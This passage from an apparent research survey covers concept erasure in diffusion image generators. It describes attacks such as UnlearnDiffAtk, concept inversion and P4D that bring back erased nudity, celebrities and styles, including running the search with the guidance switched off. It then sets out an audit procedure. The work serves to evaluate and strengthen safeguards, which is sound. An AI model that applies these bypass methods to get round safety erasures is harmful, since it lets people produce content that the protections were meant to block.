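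| Input | Van Gogh's style | Celebrity | Nudity, NudeNet | Nudity, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2.0 (76.0) | 38.0 (100) | 21.2 (94.1) | 2.5 (35.6) |
| Ring-A-Bell | 6.0 (90.0) | 12.0 (56.0) | 50.5 (96.8) | 20.0 (70.5) |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 32.0 (96.0) | 98.0 (100) | 76.1 (100) | 5.6 (39.8) |
| Concept inversion | 8.0 (60.0) | 76.0 (84.0) | 74.7 (32.4) | 46.5 (3.5) |
| TINA+ | 60.0 (76.0) | 96.0 (100) | 86.4 (100) | 39.0 (42.4) |

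UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity more than twice as often as Van Gogh's style according to NudeNet, but about a sixth as often according to the strict judge. The order still reverses after dividing by the original model's rates. Nudity returns at 76% of the original rate under NudeNet and 14% under the strict judge, compared with 33% for style.

Recovery rates also depend on the attack. By the strict judge, Ring-A-Bell recovered nudity more often than the celebrity, while every other attack in the table recovered the celebrity more often. Concept inversion also recovered nudity far less often from the original model than from ESD, although the original model had nothing erased. This can only be a failure of the search, and it is a reason not to read much into small differences within any one column.

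### Which differences hold across studies

Without an attack, ESD lets more nudity through than styles or objects. In the RECORD tests, its nudity rate of 49.2% was more than twice its highest rate for an object, and its rate for Van Gogh was 3.4%. Zhang and colleagues found 20% for nudity and at most 14% for objects. For Van Gogh's style, they found 2% when it had to be the classifier's first choice and 16% when it only had to be in the top three. Moon and colleagues found 34.3% for unsafe content and 9.8% for styles. Under the strict judge in *VisualErase*, however, the rates were nearly equal, at 2.5% for nudity and 2.0% for style.

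This isn't true of every erasure method. With EraseDiff, SalUn and ScissorHands, direct requests for nudity succeeded at most 7% of the time. Damage to the models may account for some of that reduction. In the *VisualErase* tests, SalUn's nudity model had an FID of 31.1, compared with 14.0 for the original model (lower is better).

Searches that rely on CLIP's text space rarely recover people's likenesses, but learned embeddings usually do. Ring-A-Bell stayed below 5% for celebrities in the benchmark by Moon and colleagues. In *VisualErase*, it reached 12% on ESD, while concept inversion reached 76% on the same model.

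By contrast, the studies don't agree on how the four kinds of concept rank by recovery rate under the stronger attacks. The ranking changes with the attack, the erasure method and the detector.

### Words, bodies, brushwork and faces

Moon and colleagues suggest that unsafe content is hard to erase because many different words can produce it. Their prompts for violence came from themes such as war and murder, so a prompt could describe violence without using the erased word. A celebrity, by contrast, usually appears under one name. The results for UCE, which edits the model's response to a list of phrases, fit this explanation. With ordinary prompts, UCE reduced celebrities to 0.1% of images but unsafe content only to 60.3%, compared with 64.7% for the original model.

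The number of words for a concept can't fully explain these differences. Artists have names too, yet their styles still came back in 36.3% of images after erasure with UCE. Objects can be described in many ways, and Saha and colleagues found that erasure weakened as the wording moved further from the erased name, but objects don't come back more reliably than people.

Concepts may also come back at different rates because some vary more than others in how they appear in a picture. Nudity is a property of bodies, which the model must still be able to draw in many poses and settings. *VisualErase* reports that nudity varies more in pose, anatomy and composition than a style or a face does. TINA+ still recovered nudity in 8 of 118 cases when training changed only the attention layers, and in one case when training changed all the layers outside cross-attention. For Van Gogh's style, changing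 only the attention layers stopped the attack completely. These results support the idea that nudity depends on more of the network, but the counts are small, and the style training used 1,000 pairs of images while the nudity training used 109.

A style affects the whole picture, and researchers disagree about whether that makes it easier or harder to erase. In tests on Flux, *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) found styles easiest to erase and small objects hardest, and attributes the result for styles to their effect on the image's overall appearance. It also notes that Flux seems to lack many styles already, which would make them look easy to erase too. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that Receler failed to erase 100 styles at once, possibly because it uses a mask to choose which pixels to change and a style has no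 fixed location. But Receler had the lowest rate for styles of any method in Moon and colleagues' benchmark, at 3.8%, so the mask can't be a general obstacle to erasing styles. Receler may have failed because there were too many styles to erase at once.

A face is a very specific target, and Han and colleagues argue that text tokens, unlike learned embeddings, are too coarse to specify one accurately. UnlearnDiffAtk seems to be a counterexample, since it adds text tokens to the prompt and succeeded 98% of the time for a celebrity on ESD. But it keeps the original wording, and that ESD model still drew the celebrity in 38% of images when prompted with the name. The added tokens only had to strengthen a name that partly worked. On STEREO, where the name alone never produced the face, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded, while TINA+ recovered the face 94% of the time. Text may be enough to restore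 a weakened name but not to describe a face from scratch.

### Famous and little-known people and artists

Nearly all of these tests use famous people and artists. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) criticizes an earlier evaluation for testing only three white male public figures and Van Gogh, but the artists it adds, Picasso, Monet and Pollock, are also famous.

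Fame matters because a generator can't imitate everyone in its training data. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images it needs to imitate someone. They assembled four sets of 400 people or artists, counted each one's training images, and generated 1,000 new images of each. They then looked for the count at which the new images' resemblance to the training images jumped. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this was 364 images for celebrities, 234 for politicians, 112 for classical artists and 198 for modern ones, compared with the roughly 213,000 training images for Van Gogh.

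A person with 50 training images would therefore probably seem perfectly erased even from a model that no one had edited. A low recovery rate for such a person can't show whether the erasure worked, and a high one would suggest that the model had learned the face from the attack. Style scores are harder to interpret below the threshold. The average similarity there was near 0 for faces but about 0.2 for styles, so styles show some resemblance even when the model has learned little.

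It is less clear whether concepts far above the threshold are harder to erase than those just above it. Testing this would require erasing people and artists across the whole range and attacking each model in the same way, which none of these studies does. The concepts would also differ in more than their number of images. For example, Verma and colleagues think politicians need fewer images than celebrities because politicians appear alone in about twice as many of their images.

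The images are also hard to count because captions may use several names for one person. One celebrity seemed to have only 172 training images, but the model imitated the face well. Another 12,177 images had captions with a spelling of the name that differed by one letter.

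## What the attacks show about hidden and removed knowledge

Recovery rates measure how a model responds to particular inputs after a concept has been erased, but researchers also use them to infer what the model still contains. If an attack makes a model generate churches after that concept was erased, they infer that erasure had only hidden it. They infer that erasure may have removed the concept if every attack fails. Whether these inferences hold depends on what erasure does inside the model.

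### Input filters, avoidance and removal

Pham and colleagues regard erasure as an input filter that blocks certain prompts but leaves the concept in the model, "remapped to new embeddings". They saw this pattern in all seven methods they tested, although the methods work very differently, and left the explanation to future research.

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which erasure could work, depending on which part of the denoiser's prediction it changes. At each step, the prediction tells the sampler how to make the noisy latent $z_t$ more probable given the prompt $c$. Bayes' rule splits this direction into two parts:

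$$\nabla_{z_t} \log p(z_t \mid c) = \nabla_{z_t} \log p(z_t) + \nabla_{z_t} \log p(c \mid z_t)$$

The first term on the right leads toward images to which the model assigns high probability regardless of the prompt. The other term leads toward images that fit the prompt, and guidance amplifies this second term.

The two accounts of erasure predict different results. In guidance-based avoidance, the word "church" no longer steers the model toward churches, though the model can still produce them. In destruction-based removal, the word still steers the model toward churches, but erasure has lowered their unconditional likelihood, so the model generates something similar instead.

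| Test | Avoidance | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Text attacks | Another prompt or embedding can steer the model to a church | No prompt works, because the model has no likely church to reach |
| Partial images | The model finishes a half-formed church | The model turns it into something else |
| Added noise | Noise can push generation back onto a path to a church | Noise leads to other images |
| Gradual erasure | The output soon jumps away from churches and varies from image to image | Churches degrade steadily into the same nearby thing |

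If a model resists text attacks, the erased concept may be gone or only hidden. An input filter that covered every possible text would defeat all such attacks, even if the denoiser could still draw an erased concept such as churches. Tests with images and noise can reveal this hidden knowledge because they don't depend on finding the right words.

Measuring the unconditional likelihood directly would be better, but even the original model would rarely draw a church from an empty prompt, so counting churches would take a huge number of images. The noise likelihoods that Rusanovsky and colleagues measured can't replace such a count, because they depend only on the length of the latent.

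### How seven erasure methods compare

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artists' styles, generating more than 100,000 images. One of them, RECE, extends UCE by repeatedly finding embeddings that still produce the concept and erasing those too. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that the model should have kept.

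| Method | Name only | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Added noise | Original ran 5 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
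| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

UCE and both versions of ESD look like avoidance, since every probe brought the concept back fairly often. Gradient ascent looks most like removal, and task vectors come fairly close. RECE would be easy to misjudge from a single test, because it did about as well as gradient ascent under UnlearnDiffAtk, but textual inversion recovered the concept in 58.2% of images. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

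Inpainting results don't fit the division between methods that hide a concept and methods that remove it. Task vector models resisted textual inversion but still filled in recognizable parts of erased concepts. CLIP's similarity between the filled-in area and the concept's name was 25.9 for task vectors, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u. By this measure, ESD-u had lost more of the concept than the two methods that supposedly removed it. But the scores may largely reflect how well each model continues the visible part of the picture. ESD-u changes the layers that process image features, which could make it worse at this.

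General damage could again explain some of the apparent removals, since the three methods that best resisted textual inversion also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Damage that affected all concepts equally can't account for the whole difference in recovery rates, because gradient ascent's accuracy on unrelated concepts was still about 70% of UCE's, while its recovery rate under textual inversion was less than a hundredth of UCE's. But the damage may also have made textual inversion less effective. Running the same attack for a concept that the model was supposed to keep would test this. If inversion also fails to recover golf balls from a model with churches erased, its failure to recover churches is only weak evidence that they were removed.

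Lu and colleagues trained their ESD models for 200 steps, while the original ESD paper used 1,000. Longer training might have made ESD look less like avoidance.

### Tracing a concept as erasure grows stronger

To test the last prediction, Lu and colleagues prompted models with the concept's name at increasing strengths of erasure. At each strength, they generated 25 images per concept, averaged the images' CLIP embeddings and measured the distance from the original model's average. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew fairly steadily, and the images often converged on one replacement. With ESD, the images changed abruptly, moved less as the erasure grew stronger, and were more varied.

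The results match the predictions, but the training objectives could produce the same curves whether the knowledge is hidden or removed. ESD trains toward a target calculated from a frozen copy of the model, so its output should stabilize as it nears that target. Gradient ascent rewards ever larger errors on pictures of the concept and has no such stopping point. The scales also differ, so a line that is straight on one can be curved on another. Task vector strength multiplies a fixed change in the weights, while ESD and gradient ascent change the model through training.

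Consistent replacements are also weak evidence that a concept has been removed. Pham and colleagues trained their Ablating Concepts models to draw a kangaroo instead of a parachute, which is about as consistent as a replacement can be, yet concept inversion still recovered parachutes.

### Evidence from inside the denoiser

In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens and colleagues studied activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute while it generates an image. They recorded activations at the denoiser's narrowest layer and in the block just before it, where earlier work had found that activations reflect an image's meaning. They measured how far each model's activations were from those of the original model when generating an image in Van Gogh's style. As a reference, they also gave the original model a prompt for a sports car.

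When recovery prompts made erased models produce Van Gogh's style, their activations were about as far from the original model's as those for the sports car. When the erased models were asked plainly for his style, their activations stayed much closer to the original model's, but the images didn't show the style. Beerens and colleagues conclude that erasure leaves the information in the denoiser and changes how the denoiser responds to text embeddings. They think this could matter for copyright law, because the weights would still contain information derived from an artist's work.

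The distances alone don't support that conclusion. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, one for style and one for everything else, such as subject and layout.

| Run | Style | Everything else | Distance from the original's Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, Van Gogh | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Original model, sports car | 0 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Erased model, plain request | 0 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Recovered by the same style features | 3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
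| Recovered by different features | −3 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

The plain request stays close because it changes little except the style. Both kinds of recovery are as far away as the sports car, although only one uses the original style features. A large distance could therefore mean either that the model reached the same knowledge in another way or that it built a lookalike from other knowledge.

RECORD's 64-token prompts would probably greatly change an image's subject and layout on any model. Running them on the original model would show how much of the distance comes from the prompts. AdvUnlearn would provide another check, since its denoiser is unchanged and still has the style. If the distance were just as large for images recovered from AdvUnlearn, it could not be used to tell whether knowledge had survived.

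### Adding the missing activations back

The direction of a change in activations can be more informative than its size. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) study this direction in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* using sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They ran the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They selected 30 features that responded strongly to the concept in the original model but weakly after erasure. During generation, they added the original model's average response on these features to the erased model's activations, without changing the prompt or weights.

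The tests covered 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. A concept counted as recovered if it appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than with randomly chosen features. This happened in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 5 of 19 for artists' styles. Van Gogh's style appeared in at most 15% of images.

These figures come from the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene. Shi and colleagues call them exploratory because earlier test results had influenced some of the settings. When they fixed the settings in advance and generated new images, cats returned in 7 of 48 images (15%) from a UCE model, compared with 76% in the exploratory test. With random features, cats returned in none of 48.

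The successes show that the erased model can still turn these internal signals into a recognizable cat. However, the signals came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Some of the information needed to draw the cat may have come from outside the erased model, as with a learned embedding. Shi and colleagues leave open how much knowledge the model retained.

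Failed attempts to recover a concept are just as hard to interpret. The selected features failed to restore Van Gogh's brushwork, but adding the whole average difference in activations brought it back. His style had seemed resistant because the selected features were a poor way to restore it.

### What a success proves

A successful attack proves that the erased model can produce the concept, or something a detector mistakes for it, when given the attack's input. It doesn't show which part of the system made this possible. Comparing the result with that of a model that never learned the concept helps estimate how much the input contributed, but doesn't show where in the system the rest comes from.

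*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning restores suppressed concepts, which suggests that erasure may leave important parts of the model's ability to generate them intact. But fine-tuning on pictures of a concept can also teach it to the model again.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) largely avoids this problem. It reports that erased knowledge returned even after fine-tuning on data unrelated to the target, and that the networks tended to return to their original internal encoding. This is much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, because the new data didn't contain the erased knowledge. The paper leaves tests on larger models used in practice to future work.

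Even deleting weights may not remove a concept completely. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) examines models that had concepts erased with ConceptPrune, which deletes the weights linked to a concept. In a preliminary test, the researchers assumed that an attacker knew whether each deleted weight had been positive or negative, then estimated its size from the remaining weights. This partly restored the concept, and correct signs mattered far more than correct sizes. But the signs are information about the original model, at one bit per deleted weight, so the test shows how much an attacker could do with them but doesn't show that the pruned model still contains them.

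### What a failure proves

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches for 6% of prompts against both ScissorHands and AdvUnlearn, although the two models were very different. ScissorHands's images had deteriorated badly, with an FID of 68.02 compared with 16.70 for the original model (lower is better). Beerens and colleagues cite this loss of quality to explain why their own attacks did so poorly against ScissorHands.

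AdvUnlearn's FID was only 18.06, so damage to image quality can't explain its low score. The attack was a poor test of that model. Two other text searches recovered churches for 2% and 4% of prompts, but concept inversion recovered them for 36%. The denoiser was unchanged in all of these tests.

Damage doesn't rule out removal, however. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that any robust erasure must affect related concepts, because a model represents them with overlapping activations. They derive the bound

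$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of the erased concept's region of activation space that overlaps with other concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept. The bound $\gamma$ limits the average change in activations for other concepts, and the constant $L$ limits how much a given change in activations can alter the chance of drawing a concept. If there is any overlap, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ can't both be zero. The proof depends on the assumption that changes in the shared region carry over to a corresponding share of prompts for other concepts.

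Their experiments on objects fit the argument. STEREO almost never drew the erased object when prompted with its name, but its accuracy on related concepts fell to 18.0% of the original model's. The figure was 32.0% after erasing "castle", which had little overlap with other concepts, and 1.8% after erasing "dog", which had a lot. If the argument is right, a model that had truly lost churches should also have trouble with chapels. Damage limited to related concepts would fit removal better than damage to everything. STEREO's accuracy on unrelated concepts also fell, to 70.8% of the original's, so the damage was greater for related concepts but not limited to them.

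However, a method can damage related concepts much more than unrelated ones without removing the target concept. Safe Latent Diffusion doesn't change the model's weights at all, yet it had the lowest recovery rate of the thirteen methods, 0.5%, on prompts that described an object's usual surroundings without naming it. It also cut accuracy on related concepts to 58.8% of the original model's, while accuracy on unrelated concepts fell much less.

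## What a convincing evaluation of erasure must include

An attack on an erased model may fail because the search was poor rather than because the erasure succeeded. Researchers studying image classifiers had the same problem years earlier, and their experience has shaped ideas about what a fair test requires.

### Defenses that only blocked the search

A change too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a church as a parachute. An attacker usually finds such altered pictures, called adversarial examples, by following the classifier's gradient over many small steps. By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defenses against this kind of search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with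 full access to the network. In seven, the gradient no longer led the search to a working change, although such changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to this problem and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Some of these defenses cleaned each picture $x$ with a function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$, and $g$ had no usable gradient. But cleaning barely changed the picture, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker could use the approximation

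$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_y f(y)\Big|_{y=g(x)}$$

The attack runs the whole protected system, including $g$, but skips $g$ when it calculates the gradient. Athalye and colleagues attacked defenses that altered pictures at random by averaging the gradient over many alterations. The two defenses that didn't block gradients trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the claims for at least one of them held up.

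Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of blocked gradients, such as an attack without gradients beating one that has them, or the success rate falling when larger changes are allowed. Some results for AdvUnlearn models look similar. ReLAPSe, which doesn't use the erased model's gradients, did far better than UnlearnDiffAtk, and RECORD recovered nudity less often with 64 tokens than with 32. These results don't prove that gradients are blocked, since ReLAPSe can also rewrite the whole request. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) also warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a model without these signs may still block gradients.

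Another sign of a weak attack doesn't apply to erasure. An attacker who can change a picture without limit can always fool a classifier, for example by replacing a church with a parachute, so if such an attack fails, it must be weak. But an erased model may have no prompt that recovers the concept, so even a strong attack can fail.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost no classifier defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. They still defeated all thirteen defenses they examined, at least in part. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses.

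By this standard, running UnlearnDiffAtk on a new erasure method is a good start, but it isn't an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues also warn against objectives that don't track success, because an attack can optimize such an objective perfectly and still fail. UnlearnDiffAtk may have this weakness, because its objective reflects the finished image only indirectly.

### P4D with the guidance switched off

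P4D gives the clearest parallel in concept erasure. Its search against models with run-time guidance worked better when Chin and colleagues turned the guidance off during the search and back on only for the test. The table gives the percentage of nudity prompts that succeeded in each case.

| Protected model | P4D version | Guidance on during search | Guidance off during search |
|---|---|---|---|
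| SLD-Max | New prompt (N) | 25.67 | 40.98 |
| SLD-Max | Inserted tokens (K) | 38.69 | 39.11 |
| SLD-Strong | New prompt (N) | 34.03 | 50.25 |
| SLD-Strong | Inserted tokens (K) | 37.84 | 42.79 |
| Negative prompt | New prompt (N) | 25.44 | 27.93 |
| Negative prompt | Inserted tokens (K) | 20.36 | 32.46 |

The protection was the same in every test, so the lower attack success rate for SLD-Max understated what an attacker could do. But the gain ranged from 0.4 to 16 percentage points, so no standard correction would work for a test that left the guidance on.

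The experiment doesn't prove that bad gradients were the cause, because switching the guidance off also changes the objective. A closer match to the classifier attack would keep the guidance in the prediction and leave it out only when calculating the gradient. For classifiers, Athalye and colleagues found that skipping the obstructive step in both places worked much worse than skipping it only in the gradient. P4D might therefore do even better if it kept the guidance in the prediction.

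### What happens when results are pooled

Against ESD, P4D-N succeeded on 50.65% of the nudity prompts and P4D-K on 47.19%. Chin and colleagues also counted a prompt as a success if either version worked, which raised the rate to 66.58%. The two versions must therefore have shared successes on

$$50.65 + 47.19 - 66.58 = 31.26$$

percent of the prompts. If their successes had been independent, the pooled rate would have been about 74%. It was lower because prompts that were easy for one version tended to be easy for the other.

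Pooling three prompt lengths for P4D-N had a larger effect. The separate rates were 54.85%, 50.65% and 59.00%, and the pooled rate was 77.91%. Chin and colleagues recommend pooling as an efficient way to find weaknesses, and it gives a better idea of what a persistent attacker could achieve. But each pooled prompt had three searches and nine test images, so comparing 77.91% with another attack's single run would be unfair.

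### How recent papers test robustness

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) describes a method that retrains the cross-attention keys and values. It pushes the concept's representation away from the original while keeping it close to a generic one, such as "person" for a celebrity. The paper tests models with nudity erased against two attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk and concept inversion. UnlearnDiffAtk raised the success rate from 8% to 83% for the new method and from 26% to 92% for ESD. Concept inversion succeeded 20% of the time against the new method and 69% against ESD.

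These results support the paper's modest conclusion that the method resists attacks better than several others but remains vulnerable. They also show why an evaluation needs more than one attack. Against DUO, an erasure method that trains on preferences between pairs of images, concept inversion succeeded 1% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 47%.

The paper tests erasure on nudity, celebrities, styles and characters, but it runs the adversarial prompt attacks only on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It justifies this choice by saying that many prompts can produce nudity, which makes its erasure harder to protect. But the order in which concepts come back depends on the attack and the detector, so the nudity results don't show how well the other erasures would hold up. The paper also applies its method to two newer generators, Flux and Z-Image, but doesn't attack either. For a noise-based attack,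 it shows only sample images.

*Concept Acupuncturist*, also from October 2026, doesn't search for prompts on SDXL-Turbo, the main generator it tests. Besides the transferred UnlearnDiffAtk prompts described earlier, Xiahou and colleagues use only two existing prompt lists for nudity. The table shows the percentage of images that contained the concept for the transferred prompts and for ordinary ones, all with four denoising steps.

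| Concept | Original, ordinary | Original, transferred | Erased, ordinary | Erased, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 99.2 | 44.3 | 29.6 | 15.9 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 21.7 |
| Van Gogh's style | 92.3 | 14.1 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Nudity | 88.4 | 36.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

For three of the four concepts, the transferred adversarial prompts produced the concept from the erased model less often than ordinary prompts did. A rate of 21.7% for parachutes is hardly evidence of robustness when ordinary prompts produce them 54% of the time. The transferred prompts are still somewhat informative, because for all four concepts, erasure reduced their success rate by a smaller proportion than it reduced that of ordinary prompts.

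The test supports only the claim that old adversarial prompts seldom work when pasted into this model. One of the paper's two threat scenarios involves an attacker who has downloaded the weights, but none of these tests use the weights. Xiahou and colleagues themselves call for tests designed for SDXL-Turbo.

Pham, Truong and colleagues tested Diversified Unlearning against Ring-A-Bell for nudity, an indirect description for Mario and added noise for celebrities. On the AP erasure method, Diversified Unlearning lowered Ring-A-Bell's success rate with 16-token prompts from 46.32% to 38.95%, a difference of seven prompts if the set contained 95, as the percentages suggest. The resemblance score under the noise attack fell much further, from 39.63 to 14.94. The results suggest an improvement against each attack, but because each was used on a different concept, they can't show how one erased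 concept holds up against all three. They hypothesize that their method destroys the concept instead of steering around it. To test that properly, they would also need searches that use the erased model's gradients.

*M-ErasureBench* is better designed for comparing inputs, because Weng and colleagues test the same ten classes with text, embeddings and latents. They use five prompt templates with 30 seeds each, or 150 images per class, and also run the text tests on the original model. Testing a single object isn't enough, because results vary by class. With ordinary prompts, ESD still produced automobiles in 59.3% of images but birds in only 10.0%. The main gap is the lack of a control model that never learned the classes.

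Other papers from 2026 have similar strengths and gaps. *ActErase* tests nudity with MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a common combination. *GRACE* adds an attack with learned embeddings, but its comparison across Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Flux uses only ordinary prompts. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* goes beyond text prompts when testing objects and styles. It reports that its model recovered the erased concept 9.4% of the time when completing images partly generated by the original model and 7.0% of the time with added noise. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 81.1%, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the low recovery rates.

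### The steps of an audit

1. Write down the claim and the attacker before running any tests. "Ordinary users won't get churches" and "the weights no longer contain churches" require different evidence. Decide whether chapels and cathedrals count.
2. Run ordinary and reworded prompts on both the original and the erased model. Add a random baseline that gets as many tries as the attack.
3. Rerun each search on the erased model itself, using at least one attack that searches for text and one that learns embeddings. Prompts found on another model measure transfer.
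4. Adapt the attacks to the erasure method. Work out which part of the system blocks the concept, then change the objective, the starting prompt or the tokens that the search may replace. For a new architecture, this may require a new attack, as ReFlux did for Flux. Search with any run-time protection both on and off, and increase the budget until the success rate levels off.
5. Test the finished prompts and embeddings on seeds that the search didn't use. Report these results separately from those on the search seeds.
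6. Try inputs other than text, such as added noise, half-finished images and inverted photographs, if the attacker could supply them.
7. Repeat the attacks with the same effort on a model that never learned the concept or, failing that, with concepts that the original model never learned.
8. Measure image quality and the model's ability to draw related and unrelated things. Run the embedding attack on a concept that should remain, to check that the attack works on this model.
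9. Report the number of searches, steps, images and retries, with the computing time. Give every run's result before pooling any of them, and include a range of uncertainty.

### An invented audit of an erased church

The model, the audit and all the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has retrained a generator's cross-attention layers so that "church" produces a barn, and has also trained the model against prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk. The developer claims that no text prompt or embedding will make the model draw a church, even if an attacker has the weights.

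The auditor counts chapels and cathedrals as churches. A classifier checks every image, and two people confirm each church it finds. Each text test uses 50 prompts, with four new seeds per prompt. The table gives the number of churches in 200 images.

| Test | Original model | Erased model | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that name a church | 172 | 4 | 2 |
| Reworded prompts | 150 | 18 | 8 |
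| Best of 40 random additions | 174 | 12 | 4 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, 40 iterations | 182 | 30 | 6 |
| Adapted text search, 400 iterations | 184 | 76 | 10 |
| Learned embeddings | 176 | 124 | 36 |
| Inverted photographs of churches | 192 | 182 | 178 |

The standard UnlearnDiffAtk search recovers churches in 15% of images, only nine percentage points more than random text. But it keeps the original request, including the word "church", which the erasure redirects most strongly. When the auditor removes that word, lets the search replace the whole prompt and allows ten times as many iterations, the rate rises to 38%. Doubling the iterations again adds only two churches, so the auditor stops there. Giving the random baseline 400 tries per prompt raises its count from 12 to 17, so extra attempts alone can't explain the improvement.

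The adapted prompts work for 29 of the 50 requests (58%) with the seeds used in the search. The 38% on new seeds is a better estimate of how often they would work for someone who can't choose the seed.

To estimate the uncertainty, the auditor uses the usual approximation for a 95% range,

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ is the number of independent results. With $p = 0.38$ and $n = 200$, the margin is about 7 percentage points. But four images from one prompt aren't fully independent. If they always agreed, there would be only 50 independent results, and the margin would be about 13 points. Even on that cautious assumption, the erased model's rate is between 18 and 48 points higher than the never-trained model's.

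The auditor learned five embeddings on each model and made 40 images with each embedding. Those from the erased model produced 31, 29, 9, 33 and 22 images of churches, and those from the never-trained model produced 4, 11, 6, 9 and 6. An auditor who learned only one embedding on the erased model could have got the one that produced 9 and concluded that the erasure had worked.

The inverted photographs are almost no evidence that the erased model retains the concept, because the never-trained model reproduces them nearly as often. The model's other abilities are mostly intact. It draws golf balls in 184 of 200 images, compared with 188 for the original, but town halls fall from 168 to 120. Embeddings learned for golf balls work well on both the erased and the never-trained model, so a faulty attack doesn't explain the never-trained model's low church counts.

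The auditor's verdict might read:

The claim that churches were erased is false. Prompts that name a church produce one in 2% of images, down from 86% before erasure, but an attacker who has the weights can raise this to 38% using text and 62% using learned embeddings. The same attacks reach 5% and 18% on a model that never learned churches, so the erased model has retained a substantial part of the concept. Erasure has also made the model worse at drawing town halls.

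If every attack on the erased model had failed, the conclusion would have needed more caution. With no churches in 200 independent images, the 95% upper limit on an attack's success rate is about 1.5%; with only 50, it is about 6%. Each limit applies only to the attack and budget tested. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single working attack can defeat a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

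## Does erasure that can be attacked still reduce misuse?

An erased model that fails an audit may still prevent a lot of misuse, because audits measure what a skilled attacker can do and most users aren't skilled. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes concept erasure as the main technique for making downloadable image generators safer, since users can easily remove filters. How much erasure reduces misuse depends on how hard people will try to generate the concept and what other generators they could use.

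### Casual users

Although critical of erasure, Pham and colleagues found that all seven methods they attacked worked against plain requests. When the prompt named one of two celebrities, the five methods that change weights cut the share of images in which the person was recognized from 90.9% to between 0.0% and 4.8%. A negative prompt cut it only to 44.7%. Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure can protect against "obviously-offensive text inputs".

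One attack that recovers erased concepts requires the model's weights, example images and computing power, and the search for a recovery prompt can take about half an hour. Someone who types a request into an app usually has none of these, and may not know that the developer has erased anything.

Erasure also helps people who never wanted the concept. For example, many I2P prompts contain no explicit words, and ESD-u prevented most of the nudity they produced before erasure. These users have no reason to look for a recovery prompt, so attacks don't reduce this benefit.

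But casual users do try again when they don't get what they want, and a simple retry can defeat some erasures. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* and Amara and colleagues found that a new seed or a reworded request can be enough to bring an erased concept back, and neither takes any special skill.

### One search can serve many people

An attack that is hard to develop may be easy to reuse. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, measure the difficulty of misusing a generator as the time it takes:

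$$t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha$$

Here $t_1$ is the time spent adapting the model, and $t_2$ is the time needed to make and check one image. $Q_\alpha$ is the number of images needed to reach a probability $\alpha$ of at least one success.

The same formula can describe concept inversion if $t_1$ also includes the time spent learning the embedding. The table applies it to Pham and colleagues' results for churches, with $\alpha = 95\%$.

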